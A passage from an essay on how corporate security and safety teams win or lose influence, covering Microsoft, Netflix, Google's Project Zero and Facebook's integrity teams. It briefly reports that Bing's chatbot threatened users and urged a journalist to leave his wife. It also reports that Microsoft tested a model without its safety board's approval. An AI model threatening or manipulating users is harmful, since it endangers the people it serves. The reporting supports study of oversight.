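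The decision to switch services off by default probably reduced the danger, because a flaw in the web server matters less if most customers never turn it on. Lipner and Howard report that the first final review had a significant effect on these default settings, so the security team can take some of the credit. But the bulletin counts can't separate the effect of the defaults from those of training, code review or luck. Lipner and Howard wrote that their samples were small and that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims.

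### Andrew Harris and the login flaw

Gates gave up his daily role at Microsoft in 2008. Satya Nadella became chief executive in February 2014 and staked the company's future on cloud computing, where Amazon was far ahead. That September Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff into the cloud and legal divisions. The Security Development Lifecycle survived, but executives now had a priority that mattered more to the company's growth.

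In 2016 Andrew Harris, who helped Microsoft's most sensitive customers respond to hacks, began to investigate a product that let people use all their work programs with one login. He found that a hacker who had broken into an organisation's own servers could copy the secret key that the product used to confirm users' identities. With the key, the hacker could forge a login for anyone, including the most senior administrator, and enter the organisation's cloud accounts almost without a trace. ProPublica told Harris's story in June 2024.

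Harris took this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws the company needs to fix. Its staff had once thought of themselves as the conscience of the company. Former employees told ProPublica that product divisions had listened to them more after the Gates memo, but that the effect wore off. By Harris's time the center was understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. It declined to act, arguing that the hacker would first have to get into the customer's own server, which it considered the "security boundary". Microsoft had not formally defined that term at the time.

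He then went to the team that managed the login product. According to Harris, they all agreed that the flaw was a huge issue but opposed fixing it quickly. He had proposed telling customers to turn off single login until Microsoft had a permanent solution. A product manager objected that a warning would alert hackers, that the change would inconvenience the federal government, and that it could cost Microsoft a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Single login also gave Microsoft an advantage over its competitor Okta. Harris recalls the manager calling it "a business decision, not a technical one".

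Two outside security firms publicised the technique, in 2017 and 2019, and Harris raised it again each time he learned something new. He left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had got into US government agencies through software made by SolarWinds and had used this technique to steal data from the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

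Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and much of the story is his recollection. But three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. The company replied that several reviews had reached the same assessment and that it matched the industry's consensus. That reply has some support, because other security researchers were also dismissive when the first outside firm showed them the flaw. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the hackers had used the flaw in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified.

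Even if the first refusal was an honest mistake, Harris had nowhere useful to take his objection. His superiors sent him back to the center that had already turned him down. "There is no inspector general-type thing" at Microsoft, he told ProPublica. The Final Security Review was little help either, because it examined software before release and the login product had been on sale for years.

The incentives had also changed. Nate Warfield, who worked at the center from 2016, said that people in the cloud division earned promotions by releasing something new, never by fixing a batch of security bugs. In Emerson's terms, product managers depended on their superiors for pay and promotion but on the response center for very little. The Gates memo had made those superiors want security, and the center lost influence once they wanted something else more.

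### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They forged logins using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in was preventable. The board, a panel of officials and industry experts convened by the Department of Homeland Security, interviewed 20 organisations and compared Microsoft with other cloud companies.

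One decision it criticised is a typical trade-off between security and keeping a product running smoothly. Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft replaced these by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It did not prioritise building an automatic system, so the old key still worked two years later. The risk of an old key is easy to overlook because, unlike an outage, it has no effect that customers would notice until someone steals the key.

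The board found that Microsoft's decisions together pointed to a culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It quoted the Gates memo and wrote that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It advised Microsoft's leaders to consider putting new features second until they had made substantial security improvements, much as the company had done in 2002.

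A board investigating a disaster will find bad decisions more easily than good ones, and hindsight makes the bad ones look obvious. The board's criticism of Microsoft is more convincing because it compared the company with its competitors. Other major cloud companies had faced similar attacks since 2009 and had redesigned their login systems in response, and Microsoft lacked several of the protections the board found elsewhere.

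### Nadella's order

Nadella answered in May 2024 with a memo of his own. Nadella, in *Prioritizing security above all else*, told employees that if they faced a trade-off between security and another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security". He committed the whole company to the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme that Microsoft had begun the previous November. The wording is close to that of 2002, but Nadella tried to change the incentives as well:

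- Part of senior leaders' pay now depends on progress with security. Smith told Congress that this would be a third of the part of their bonus that reflects individual performance.
- Every employee has a security priority in their performance review. Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* quotes Kathleen Hogan, then head of personnel, as writing that this was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise".
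- Deputy chief information security officers work with the main product groups. They oversee the programme together with the company's chief information security officer and report on it to senior leaders.
- A central register records security risks across the company.

The deputies and the register could have helped Harris, because a senior security official would have known about the flaw and somebody would have had to answer for leaving it open. The financial incentive for executives looks weaker. At Nadella's request, the board cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 roughly in half, to $5.2 million, because of the security failures. His total pay still rose by 63%, to about $79 million, mostly because of share awards.

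The first public test of Nadella's memo came later the same month. On 20 May Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took screenshots every few seconds and made them searchable. Outside researchers soon showed that malicious software could easily read the text Recall stored. Microsoft withdrew it from its planned June launch and brought it back the following year as an opt-in feature with encryption. The company has not said publicly whether its security staff objected before the announcement and were overruled.

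Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work on the programme at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. However, Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* points out that the company did not halt development of its main products this time, although it had done so in 2002. Product teams have had to do the security work while competing to add AI to Microsoft's products.

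The latest results look good by Microsoft's own measures. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, reports that phishing-resistant login protects 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations. It also reports that the company has deleted 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress.

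These figures are more informative than the old bulletin counts because they measure specific protections and don't depend on how many flaws outsiders find. Deleting an unused application removes a way for attackers to get in, whether or not anyone was trying to use it. But Microsoft chose the objectives and judged its own progress. None of the figures shows how often a security official delayed a release, or what happened to the official afterwards.

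There is little independent evidence on whether the overhaul has worked. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, so they could not return to check. In July 2025 hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program, that the company's first fix had not fully closed. *Accountability, oversight and AI* (Geller, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's leaders say they are seeing results from the overhaul, but their bonuses depend on it.

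### Responsible AI at the same company

Microsoft's responsible AI staff have never had an order behind them as strong as either security memo. The Office of Responsible AI, which the company set up in 2019, writes the rules that product teams must follow, asks them to assess the possible harm from a new AI system, and reviews sensitive uses such as face recognition. Its work can affect products. When Microsoft published a new version of the rules in 2022, it also withdrew tools that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces.

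A separate team, Ethics and Society, helped designers and engineers apply those rules to products. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer in March 2023 that it had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022 and dismissed the remaining members in March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told staff at a meeting after the reorganisation that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very, very high", according to a recording Platformer obtained. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused.

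The team had been useful in roughly the way Nanda recommends at Google DeepMind. It turned general principles into specific advice and invented a role-playing game to help designers foresee harm. But product teams could ship without it, and following its advice sometimes meant making the product less attractive. Before Bing's image generator launched, for example, the team suggested stopping users from entering the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did not do so. The company said it had changed the tool in other ways to address the team's concerns.

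Montgomery told the staff that the work was moving into the product teams, and Microsoft said it was spending more on responsible AI overall. The claim about spending is plausible, since in 2024 the company counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. Microsoft has also put security officials in its product groups, but they have the backing of a chief information security officer and of leaders whose pay depends partly on security results. An ethics specialist who moved into the Bing team in late 2022 would have had much less support and would have worked under a chief executive who wanted the product released quickly.

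Microsoft may also have skipped a required safety check on Bing. A Deployment Safety Board run jointly by Microsoft and OpenAI was supposed to approve OpenAI's most powerful models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022 without this approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesperson told the newspaper at the time that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. But in 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

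If these accounts are right, the Deployment Safety Board had the formal power that most safety teams lack, and a product team bypassed it by not asking for approval. A review board can be bypassed this way unless engineers cannot release a model without its approval or someone is penalized when they do. Within days of reaching the wider public in February 2023, Bing had threatened users and urged a journalist to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

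## Google and Netflix security: tools that engineers choose to use

Early in his career, Jason Chan spent two and a half years as a consultant to Microsoft, assessing products and training developers under the process that followed the Gates memo. When he joined Netflix in 2011, he couldn't use the same process. VMware, his previous employer, had released its online services about a dozen times a year, with 50 or 60 people in a room to coordinate each release, while Netflix released new code a dozen times in a morning. If security staff had insisted on reviewing every release, they would have brought the company to a halt, or engineers would have bypassed them.

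*Security for High Velocity Engineering* sets out the approach Chan developed at Netflix before he retired in 2021. When someone from another technology company told him that its chief technology officer wanted every engineer to think "security first", he replied that he wanted almost the opposite. Good engineers were expensive, and he wanted them to do the work Netflix had hired them for. The average engineer stayed for only 18 to 24 months, and he didn't want them to spend any of that time on security courses.

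### The paved road

Chan's alternative was the "paved road", a set of tools that a central team develops and supports, with security built in. A programmer who needs to encrypt customer data, for example, can call a function that the security team maintains. The programmer can also write their own code, but then has to get the encryption right and keep it working for years. Chan insists that the tools stay optional, because engineers sometimes need to try something new.

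He sums up the approach as "guardrails, not gates", meaning that engineers can keep working without waiting for approval, and the safeguards only affect them when they are about to make a dangerous mistake. The approach also suits a small team, because a tool can help everyone who adopts it without the team having to advise each engineer. Chan thinks a security team should grow more slowly than the company it serves.

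Netflix's best-known example is Wall-E, a gateway that receives internet requests before they reach an application. The company needed many new applications for the people who make its films and series, and its security staff had been giving developers long lists of requirements. Thomas (2022), in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale*, recalls that there were too many requirements and that checklists made this worse. The security staff noticed that one protection, reliably checking each user's identity, reduced the risk of an entire application. They worked with the team that ran Netflix's gateways to build this check into Wall-E, so developers no longer had to write it.

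With Wall-E, a developer could go from an empty project to a working application on the internet, with secure login, in less than ten minutes. The application usually needed no manual security review. According to Netflix's account of the project, quoted in *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021), this saved days or even weeks per application. Teams outside the studio division then took an interest, although they did not necessarily care that the project had started as a security measure. *Securing Netflix at Scale, AWS PrivEsc Playground, Career Advice*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, presents this as a way for a security team to win over developers when it can't give them orders.

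However, Wall-E appealed to developers partly because it reduced the time they spent on required security reviews. If Netflix had scrapped those reviews, teams would have had less reason to adopt the gateway. In a passage quoted by tl;dr sec, Netflix also stresses the value of "organizationally committing to a single paved road product". Someone with authority over several teams has to make that commitment and keep paying the people who maintain the product.

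Other tools at Netflix failed. Thomas lists a secure data storage service, which failed because it did not solve the problem developers actually had. According to tl;dr sec, Netflix's application security staff also learned from interviews with engineers that giving people written guidance to follow by themselves was not enough. Both failures are useful feedback. Developers who are free to refuse a bad security tool will quickly tell its makers, who may never learn that it is bad if the company orders everyone to use it.

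Thomas notes that this freedom carries a risk for security staff. If a team declines the secure tool and hackers then break into its application, the security staff may still have to deal with the consequences and be blamed for a decision they had no power to prevent.

### Google: making the error hard to write

Google's security engineers have tried to make some dangerous mistakes almost impossible. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), in which Christoph Kern, one of those engineers, draws on a decade of this work, argues that responsibility for preventing common flaws should move from individual programmers to the languages, libraries and other tools they use. The reason, according to *Safe Coding* (2025), is that many ordinary programming commands are safe only under conditions that the code doesn't make obvious, and programmers break those conditions without noticing.

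In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to send a harmful program to its visitors. For example, a programmer building a shop's review page writes a template, a page with gaps that the server fills with the text of each review. An attacker submits a review that contains a small program. If the server copies the review into the page unchanged, every visitor's browser runs the program as if the shop had written it, and the program can act in the visitor's account.

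The standard defence is to "escape" the review, which means replacing the special characters that mark the start of code with harmless substitutes. The browser then shows the attacker's program as text instead of running it. In an older template system, the programmer has to remember to escape each piece of text. A safe-by-default system escapes everything automatically, so the page is safe even if the programmer forgets about security.

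Some text needs to contain formatting code, such as a headline that the shop's editors have put in bold. A safe library gives this trusted code its own data type, and only a few carefully checked functions can produce a value of that type. If a programmer uses a customer's review where trusted code is required, the program will not compile.

Suppose a company's templates have 5,000 gaps and programmers forget to escape one in 1,000. The site would have five holes on average, and an attacker needs only one. To find them by hand, a reviewer would need to check all 5,000 gaps. With the safe library, the reviewer might need to check only the 20 places where programmers asked for an exception. Kern reports that this approach can drastically reduce common kinds of flaw across hundreds of applications.

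At Google, programmers can't approve those exceptions themselves. The company told the US standards agency NIST that code outside the safe patterns is rare and must pass an expert's review, which the software for submitting code enforces. Google's engineers therefore have less choice than Netflix's, because the library makes safe code easy to write but the required review slows down anything else.

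### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Google's best public figures come from Android, its phone operating system, and cover memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. For example, a program may set aside room for 256 characters and then accept 300, so that the last 44 overwrite something else. Attackers can use such errors to take control of a device. The older languages C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these errors, while Rust, a newer language, rejects most of them before the program can run.

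Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to Google figures relayed by ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and then below 20% in 2025, the latest year for which Google has published a figure. The drop of more than three-quarters in the number of flaws is stronger evidence than the drop in their share, because the share can also fall when people find more flaws of other kinds.

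*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one potential flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google found shortly before it would have reached the public. People have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, and one flaw is a small number to calculate a rate from. But even if the Rust code contained another 99 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

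Rust was also convenient. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than changes in C++, and engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison is fairer because Vander Stoep used changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, but teams may have picked Rust for components that were easier to write.

The tool and the company's policy contributed different things to the fall in flaws. A rough formula for the number of memory-safety flaws in new code is

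F = L × [(1 − r) × c + r × s],

where L is the amount of new code in millions of lines, r is the share written in Rust, and c and s are the numbers of flaws per million lines of C++ and Rust. With Vander Stoep's rates, a million new lines would contain about 500 flaws if half were in Rust and about 100 if nine-tenths were. The language determines s, which is already so low that improving it further would make almost no difference. What matters now is r, which depends on engineers' preferences and on the company's decisions about training, support and which projects to move.

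Google introduced Rust as an alternative rather than simply ordering everyone to switch. In the first three quarters of 2025, Android's programmers still added almost as much C++ as Rust, after subtracting deleted code. But Google also paid for the training and the groundwork, and it protected Android in ways that required nothing from programmers. For example, it hardened the memory allocator, the part of the system that gives programs memory, and this would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw in the Rust code. We can't tell from Google's figures how far Rust would have spread if the security staff had only been able to recommend it.

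### What changes after a security test

Expert advice often has much less effect than a tool that changes how people work. Andreas Poller and colleagues, in *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017), studied a software development group after security consultants had tried to break into its product. The researchers followed the group while the consultants reported the flaws they found and trained the developers, and afterwards, to see whether security would become part of the group's routine.

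The developers understood security better, but they went on designing features as before and dealt with the reported flaws in a separate phase for stabilising the product. Some acknowledged that the group needed to change, yet defended the organisational structure that stopped it from changing. The developers didn't lack information or goodwill, so another training course would probably not have helped.

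Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, spent a year studying the aftermath of a similar test at a major software vendor and found that lasting change was difficult without, for example, a dedicated person to represent security. Türpe and Poller (2017) add that Scrum, a popular way of organising programmers' work in short cycles, favours explicit requirements. Customers ask for features such as a search button, but they rarely ask for security because they assume the program will be secure.

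These are close studies of very few groups, so they can't show how common the problem is. They fit Chan's view that changing systems is better than changing people. A template that escapes text automatically would have protected the group's next feature without anyone changing a routine. But someone would have had to choose that template, install it and persuade the group to give up the old one. Poller and colleagues conclude that a security programme has to manage such organisational change as well as provide expertise and tools.

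### When the feature is the danger

Kern's methods prevent a program from doing something its developers never intended, but they don't help when the program works as intended and the result is harmful.

An app that shows family members each other's location at all times could be written in Rust, with safe templates and a login gateway, and never be hacked. A violent husband could still use it to find the wife who left him, because he is a legitimate user with the correct password. The safety team could propose that the app regularly remind people who is watching them and let them stop sharing without alerting the others, but parents who bought it to keep track of a teenager may then like it less. If the product team refuses, the safety team can't offer a more convenient alternative and has to argue that the company should accept a worse product or not launch it. Gemini's probes have the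 same limit when someone objects to the model itself.

A team that is used to offering solutions may also stop raising problems it can't solve. In his first months at Netflix, Chan saw that programmers were leaving passwords and other secrets in their code. He did not ask them to fix this, because he had no supported tool for storing secrets and feared that each team would invent a bad one. His staff first extended an existing tool, then persuaded developers to adopt it, and only then began to report the flaws. Waiting was sensible for stored passwords because a tool was on the way, but the same policy would keep the safety team silent forever about the family app.

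### Project Zero

Google also employs security researchers who publish problems whether or not anyone has a solution. Project Zero, which the company announced in 2014, looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including products made by Google's competitors and by Google itself. According to Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, its researchers do the following:

1. They send the company responsible for the software a detailed description of the flaw. Since 2025 they have also been trying out a public notice within a week, which says that they have reported a flaw but not how it works.
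2. The company has 90 days to give its users a fix. If it meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix.
3. A company that can promise a fix within another 14 days may get that much extra time.
4. If there is still no fix, Project Zero publishes anyway.

The deadline is only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a company says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details along with its own assessment of the company's response. Andrew Harris had no such rule to rely on when Microsoft declined to fix the login flaw.

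For more than a decade before they set deadlines, Google's researchers let companies choose when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that counted towards its results, and companies had fixed 95.5% of them in time. The deadlines have probably made companies faster, but Project Zero admits that some companies put its reports ahead of those from researchers who set no deadline. Some of the faster fixes may therefore have delayed other repairs.

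Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. Project Zero argues that the short-term effect is neutral, because it usually reveals only one of the flaws needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could have found another way in. Project Zero chose the policy, so this is not an independent judgement, but vendors miss few deadlines, which limits the damage if it is wrong.

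Project Zero treats Google's own product teams the same way it treats other companies. When it finds a flaw in Chrome or Android, it reports the flaw through the same channel an outsider would use, and Google (2015) confirmed that the same deadlines apply. Project Zero also refuses to give Google early warning of flaws in other companies' software that Google relies on, which it says can make things "a little awkward at the office". In August 2025, a reader commenting on *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) noted that half of the flaws listed under the new trial were in Google products, and argued that Project Zero's credibility depended on this equal treatment.

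That credibility protects the researchers inside Google. An executive who wanted to hide a flaw in Chrome would have to break a public rule, and competitors who had met the same deadline would be quick to complain. The rule also makes publication the default at Project Zero, so somebody has to intervene to stop it, whereas a safety adviser has to persuade somebody to act. Google also has a commercial reason to tolerate this, because it depends on other companies' software and looks good when its researchers find their mistakes.

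Project Zero needs little goodwill from product teams. Its researchers can study software that anyone can buy or download, so an angry product manager can't stop their research by excluding them from meetings. They offer to help with repairs, and a cooperative team will probably produce a better fix, but the deadline applies whether or not the team cooperates. An AI safety team that wants to test a model before release is in a weaker position because it needs access that the company controls. It may also find a problem, such as a tendency to deceive, that nobody knows how to fix in 90 days.

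Project Zero still depends on Google's leaders, who pay its researchers and could close it. It can embarrass a company that leaves a flaw open, but it can't stop a launch. Google's leaders seem to have shown restraint so far. Project Zero lists only ten extensions beyond its normal rules in 2,103 cases. It attributes those decisions to "Google", and four of the ten concerned flaws in Samsung modems, which Google also used in its own Pixel phones.

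## Facebook and Twitter: trust and safety teams against growth targets

Many of the harms that Facebook's safety staff studied came from the formula that decides what people see on the site. Project Zero can publish a flaw without permission from the people who wrote the software, but the safety staff could change the formula only with the agreement of colleagues whose own goals depended on it.

Trust and safety teams at online platforms deal with abuse, harmful content and manipulation. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, calls this work integrity. Outsiders know an unusual amount about its internal disputes because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on its Civic Integrity team, copied more than 1,300 internal documents and disclosed them in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Haugen, a critic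 of the company, chose which documents to copy, and they contain far more of the researchers' reasoning than of the executives'.

### Civic Integrity and the feed

Facebook's Civic Integrity team grew out of a group that built voting reminders and similar tools. After Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, the group, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, began working to counter manipulation and misinformation. Former members told TIME that they had taken an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. By late 2020 the team had roughly 300 people.

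Its hardest disputes concerned the News Feed. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the points system behind it. A like was worth one point, a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30, and these points were multiplied according to how the people were connected.

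In an invented example that leaves out the multipliers, a photo of a new baby with 200 likes and five long comments would score 350. An insulting post about a political party, with 20 likes and 40 long comments from people arguing, would score 1,220.

Zuckerberg said the change would be good for users and would reduce the time they spent on the site. Internal papers give falling comments, likes and reshares as a second motive. The new formula slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. MSI therefore became a growth target as well as a measure of users' welfare, and anyone who wanted to make the feed less angry had to explain how their proposal would affect MSI.

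### How Facebook tested a change

Platforms usually A/B test a change to the feed, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that these experiments typically run for one or two weeks. The company compares clicks, views and measures of quality between users with and without the change, then decides whether to launch. It may also judge a whole team over six to twelve months by comparing users who received the team's changes with users who did not.

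Short tests can make a safeguard look worse for business than it is. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer protections against clickbait and other poor material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years, the same users were less active than everyone else.

In November 2020, The New York Times described a similar choice. Facebook had trained a program to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and to show them less prominently. The program worked, but people opened Facebook less often. Staff then tried a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed without reducing visits, and Facebook approved it.

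One of the company's data scientists wrote the trade-off as a formula:

team's goal = engagement − β × prevalence.

Prevalence is how common harmful posts are in what people see, and β is how much engagement the company will give up to reduce it. A hypothetical change that lowered meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook's engagement metric, by 0.5% and misinformation by 10% would be worth launching only if β were above 0.05, meaning that the company would give up more than 0.05% of MSI for each 1% of misinformation removed. An integrity team could measure both effects, but executives set β.

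### Who could object

Facebook's safety staff could not veto launches, though others at the company could. Several departments reviewed important changes to the feed and recommendations, including Public Policy, which dealt with governments and politicians. In a December 2020 memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a departing data scientist complained that Public Policy often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. In July 2020, for example, decision-makers vetoed changes to group recommendations because politicians might accuse Facebook of bias during the US election.

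Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, was central to vetting such proposals. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), he called attempts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Disputes that the departments couldn't settle went to senior executives and sometimes to Zuckerberg, who also made the final decision on some individual posts.

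The company's defence was that policy staff supplied translation, political context and knowledge of regulation. They could also catch unintended bias, since a data scientist's definition of a low-quality post may fit posts by one party's supporters more than another's. But the people who judged whether a rule was fair were also responsible for maintaining good relations with governments. The memo recommends separating the two jobs, and a colleague who commented on it pointed out that Twitter already separated them.

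### Downstream MSI, from finding to decision

The best-documented ranking proposal concerned posts that spread through long chains of reshares. According to figures cited by Social Media Today, Facebook's researchers found that people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical photo or link, and five to ten times as likely after a few more shares. Among posts containing misinformation, 38% of views of link posts and 65% of views of photo posts came after two reshares.

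In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting these deep reshares. His colleagues later concentrated on one part of the formula, called downstream MSI. In simplified form, the feed ranked a post by

score = a × U + b × D,

where U is the interaction expected from the person who sees the post and D is the interaction expected from others if that person passes it on. Suppose a and b are both 1. A friend's holiday story with U = 10 and D = 2 scores 12, while a furious political post with U = 6 and D = 20 scores 26 and appears first. The integrity staff wanted to set b to zero. The holiday story would then win by 10 to 6, and nobody would have to judge whether the political post was true.

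Early tests on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. But the program that identified civic posts missed many in countries at risk of violence. An internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, therefore sets out a one-month trial of removing downstream MSI from all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the US. The trial would test three possible remedies on a combined 3% of users, with another 1% as a comparison group. Staff planned to measure misinformation and inflammatory posts, as well as MSI and visits.

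Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took the broader change to Zuckerberg in April 2020. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterwards. He was open to testing it, but she reported that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Under that condition β is close to zero, because once the loss of MSI was material, the amount of misinformation the change would prevent made little difference.

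Zuckerberg rejected some of what his integrity staff brought to the meeting but approved a plan to demote posts based on each user's own feedback. Another proposal was to act against pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* reports that these pages received 19% of all page views but 64% of misinformation views on pages, so a view of one of them was seven to eight times as likely to be misinformation as a view of other pages. The staff said that acting against the pages would not reduce daily visits or likes. After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, they "deprioritized" the idea in favour of work with a clearer benefit. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, replied that researchers had pursued it, found no significant effect at first, and remained free to continue.

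Removing downstream MSI also drew technical objections. The data scientist who wrote the memo on political influence thought it was an inefficient way to reduce harmful posts. Facebook could reduce misinformation more, for the same loss of engagement, by demoting posts that were likely to be false, and D should already be lower for a post that the system was going to demote for the next person. He also expected product teams to get around the change. If the feed ignored downstream comments but launch tests still counted them, an engineer who found another way to promote the same posts would get a good test result, and the safety team would have to make the same argument again.

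Facebook denied that its ranking was to blame for political division. In a memo written before the press reports appeared, it argued that polarisation in the US had been growing for decades before social media, and had fallen in some countries where many people use it. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but the researchers had made a narrower claim about how false and angry posts spread on the site. In August 2021, sixteen months after Stepanov's meeting, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement for such subjects outweighed the benefits.

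### Emergency powers in the 2020 election

For a few months in 2020, safety staff could get changes they couldn't get in an ordinary year. Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) says the company began planning two years ahead and expected a disputed result. Facebook stopped recommending political groups and suspended political advertising. Instagram, which Facebook owns, removed a tab showing the newest posts under a hashtag. The Markup's *Facebook's Had an Anxiety-Producing 2020* (2020) reports that the tab was back by early December.

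In the days after the election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about it were going viral and proposed an emergency change to the feed, according to Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. He agreed, and the feed began to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers, which made large news organisations more prominent. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for integrity, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary. Facebook reversed it in December.

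In November, Zuckerberg was meeting regularly with an election team of more than 300 people from across the company. He was willing to accept a much larger β for those weeks because a disaster on Facebook during the count would have hurt him far more than losing some comments, not because the staff had become more persuasive. Letting β fall again is defensible, since a measure that suppresses false rumours during a count also suppresses some legitimate posts, and users never agreed to permanent emergency measures. But only executives decided when the danger had passed.

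Even an order from senior leadership could fail. The Markup found in January 2021 that Facebook was still recommending political groups, despite a promise under oath to Congress. Staff escalated the problem to be "reviewed by Mark". One cause, according to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021), was that Facebook updated its list of political groups immediately, but some recommendation systems refreshed their copies only every 24 to 48 hours.

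### The break-up of Civic Integrity

On 2 December 2020 Facebook told staff that it was dispersing Civic Integrity. Alex Heath of The Information reported that its members would join teams in a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under Rosen, and that Chakrabarti was expected to look for another role. Rosen later denied that the company had disbanded the team, and said it had integrated the staff so that their election methods could help with other subjects, such as health. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2026 for spreading its preparedness work across teams.

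Rosen's explanation is believable but incomplete. Misinformation about vaccines spreads much like misinformation about ballots, and a specialist in one can help with the other. The new arrangement also kept the staff under an integrity executive. But it removed Chakrabarti, who had led a group with its own idea of whom it served and had taken its findings to top executives. Haugen said she stopped trusting the company to protect the public when it broke up the group, and she began collecting documents.

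Five weeks later a crowd stormed the US Capitol, and Facebook turned several of its emergency measures back on. Nobody can show that keeping the Civic Integrity team would have prevented anything, since many of the same people were still working at Facebook.

The loss of the chief executive's attention is easier to trace. By June 2022, about 60 people focused mainly on elections while others divided their time, and they met with another executive instead of Zuckerberg, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog. Meta said that summer that hundreds of people in more than 40 teams were working on the midterm elections. Both counts may be accurate if most of those hundreds had other duties. Chakrabarti, who had left the company by then, noted that its plans mentioned no temporary changes to ranking and called this "a big step backwards from 2020". The campaign group Accountable Tech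 collected his statement in *Facebook Election Backsliding*.

### Twitter changes hands

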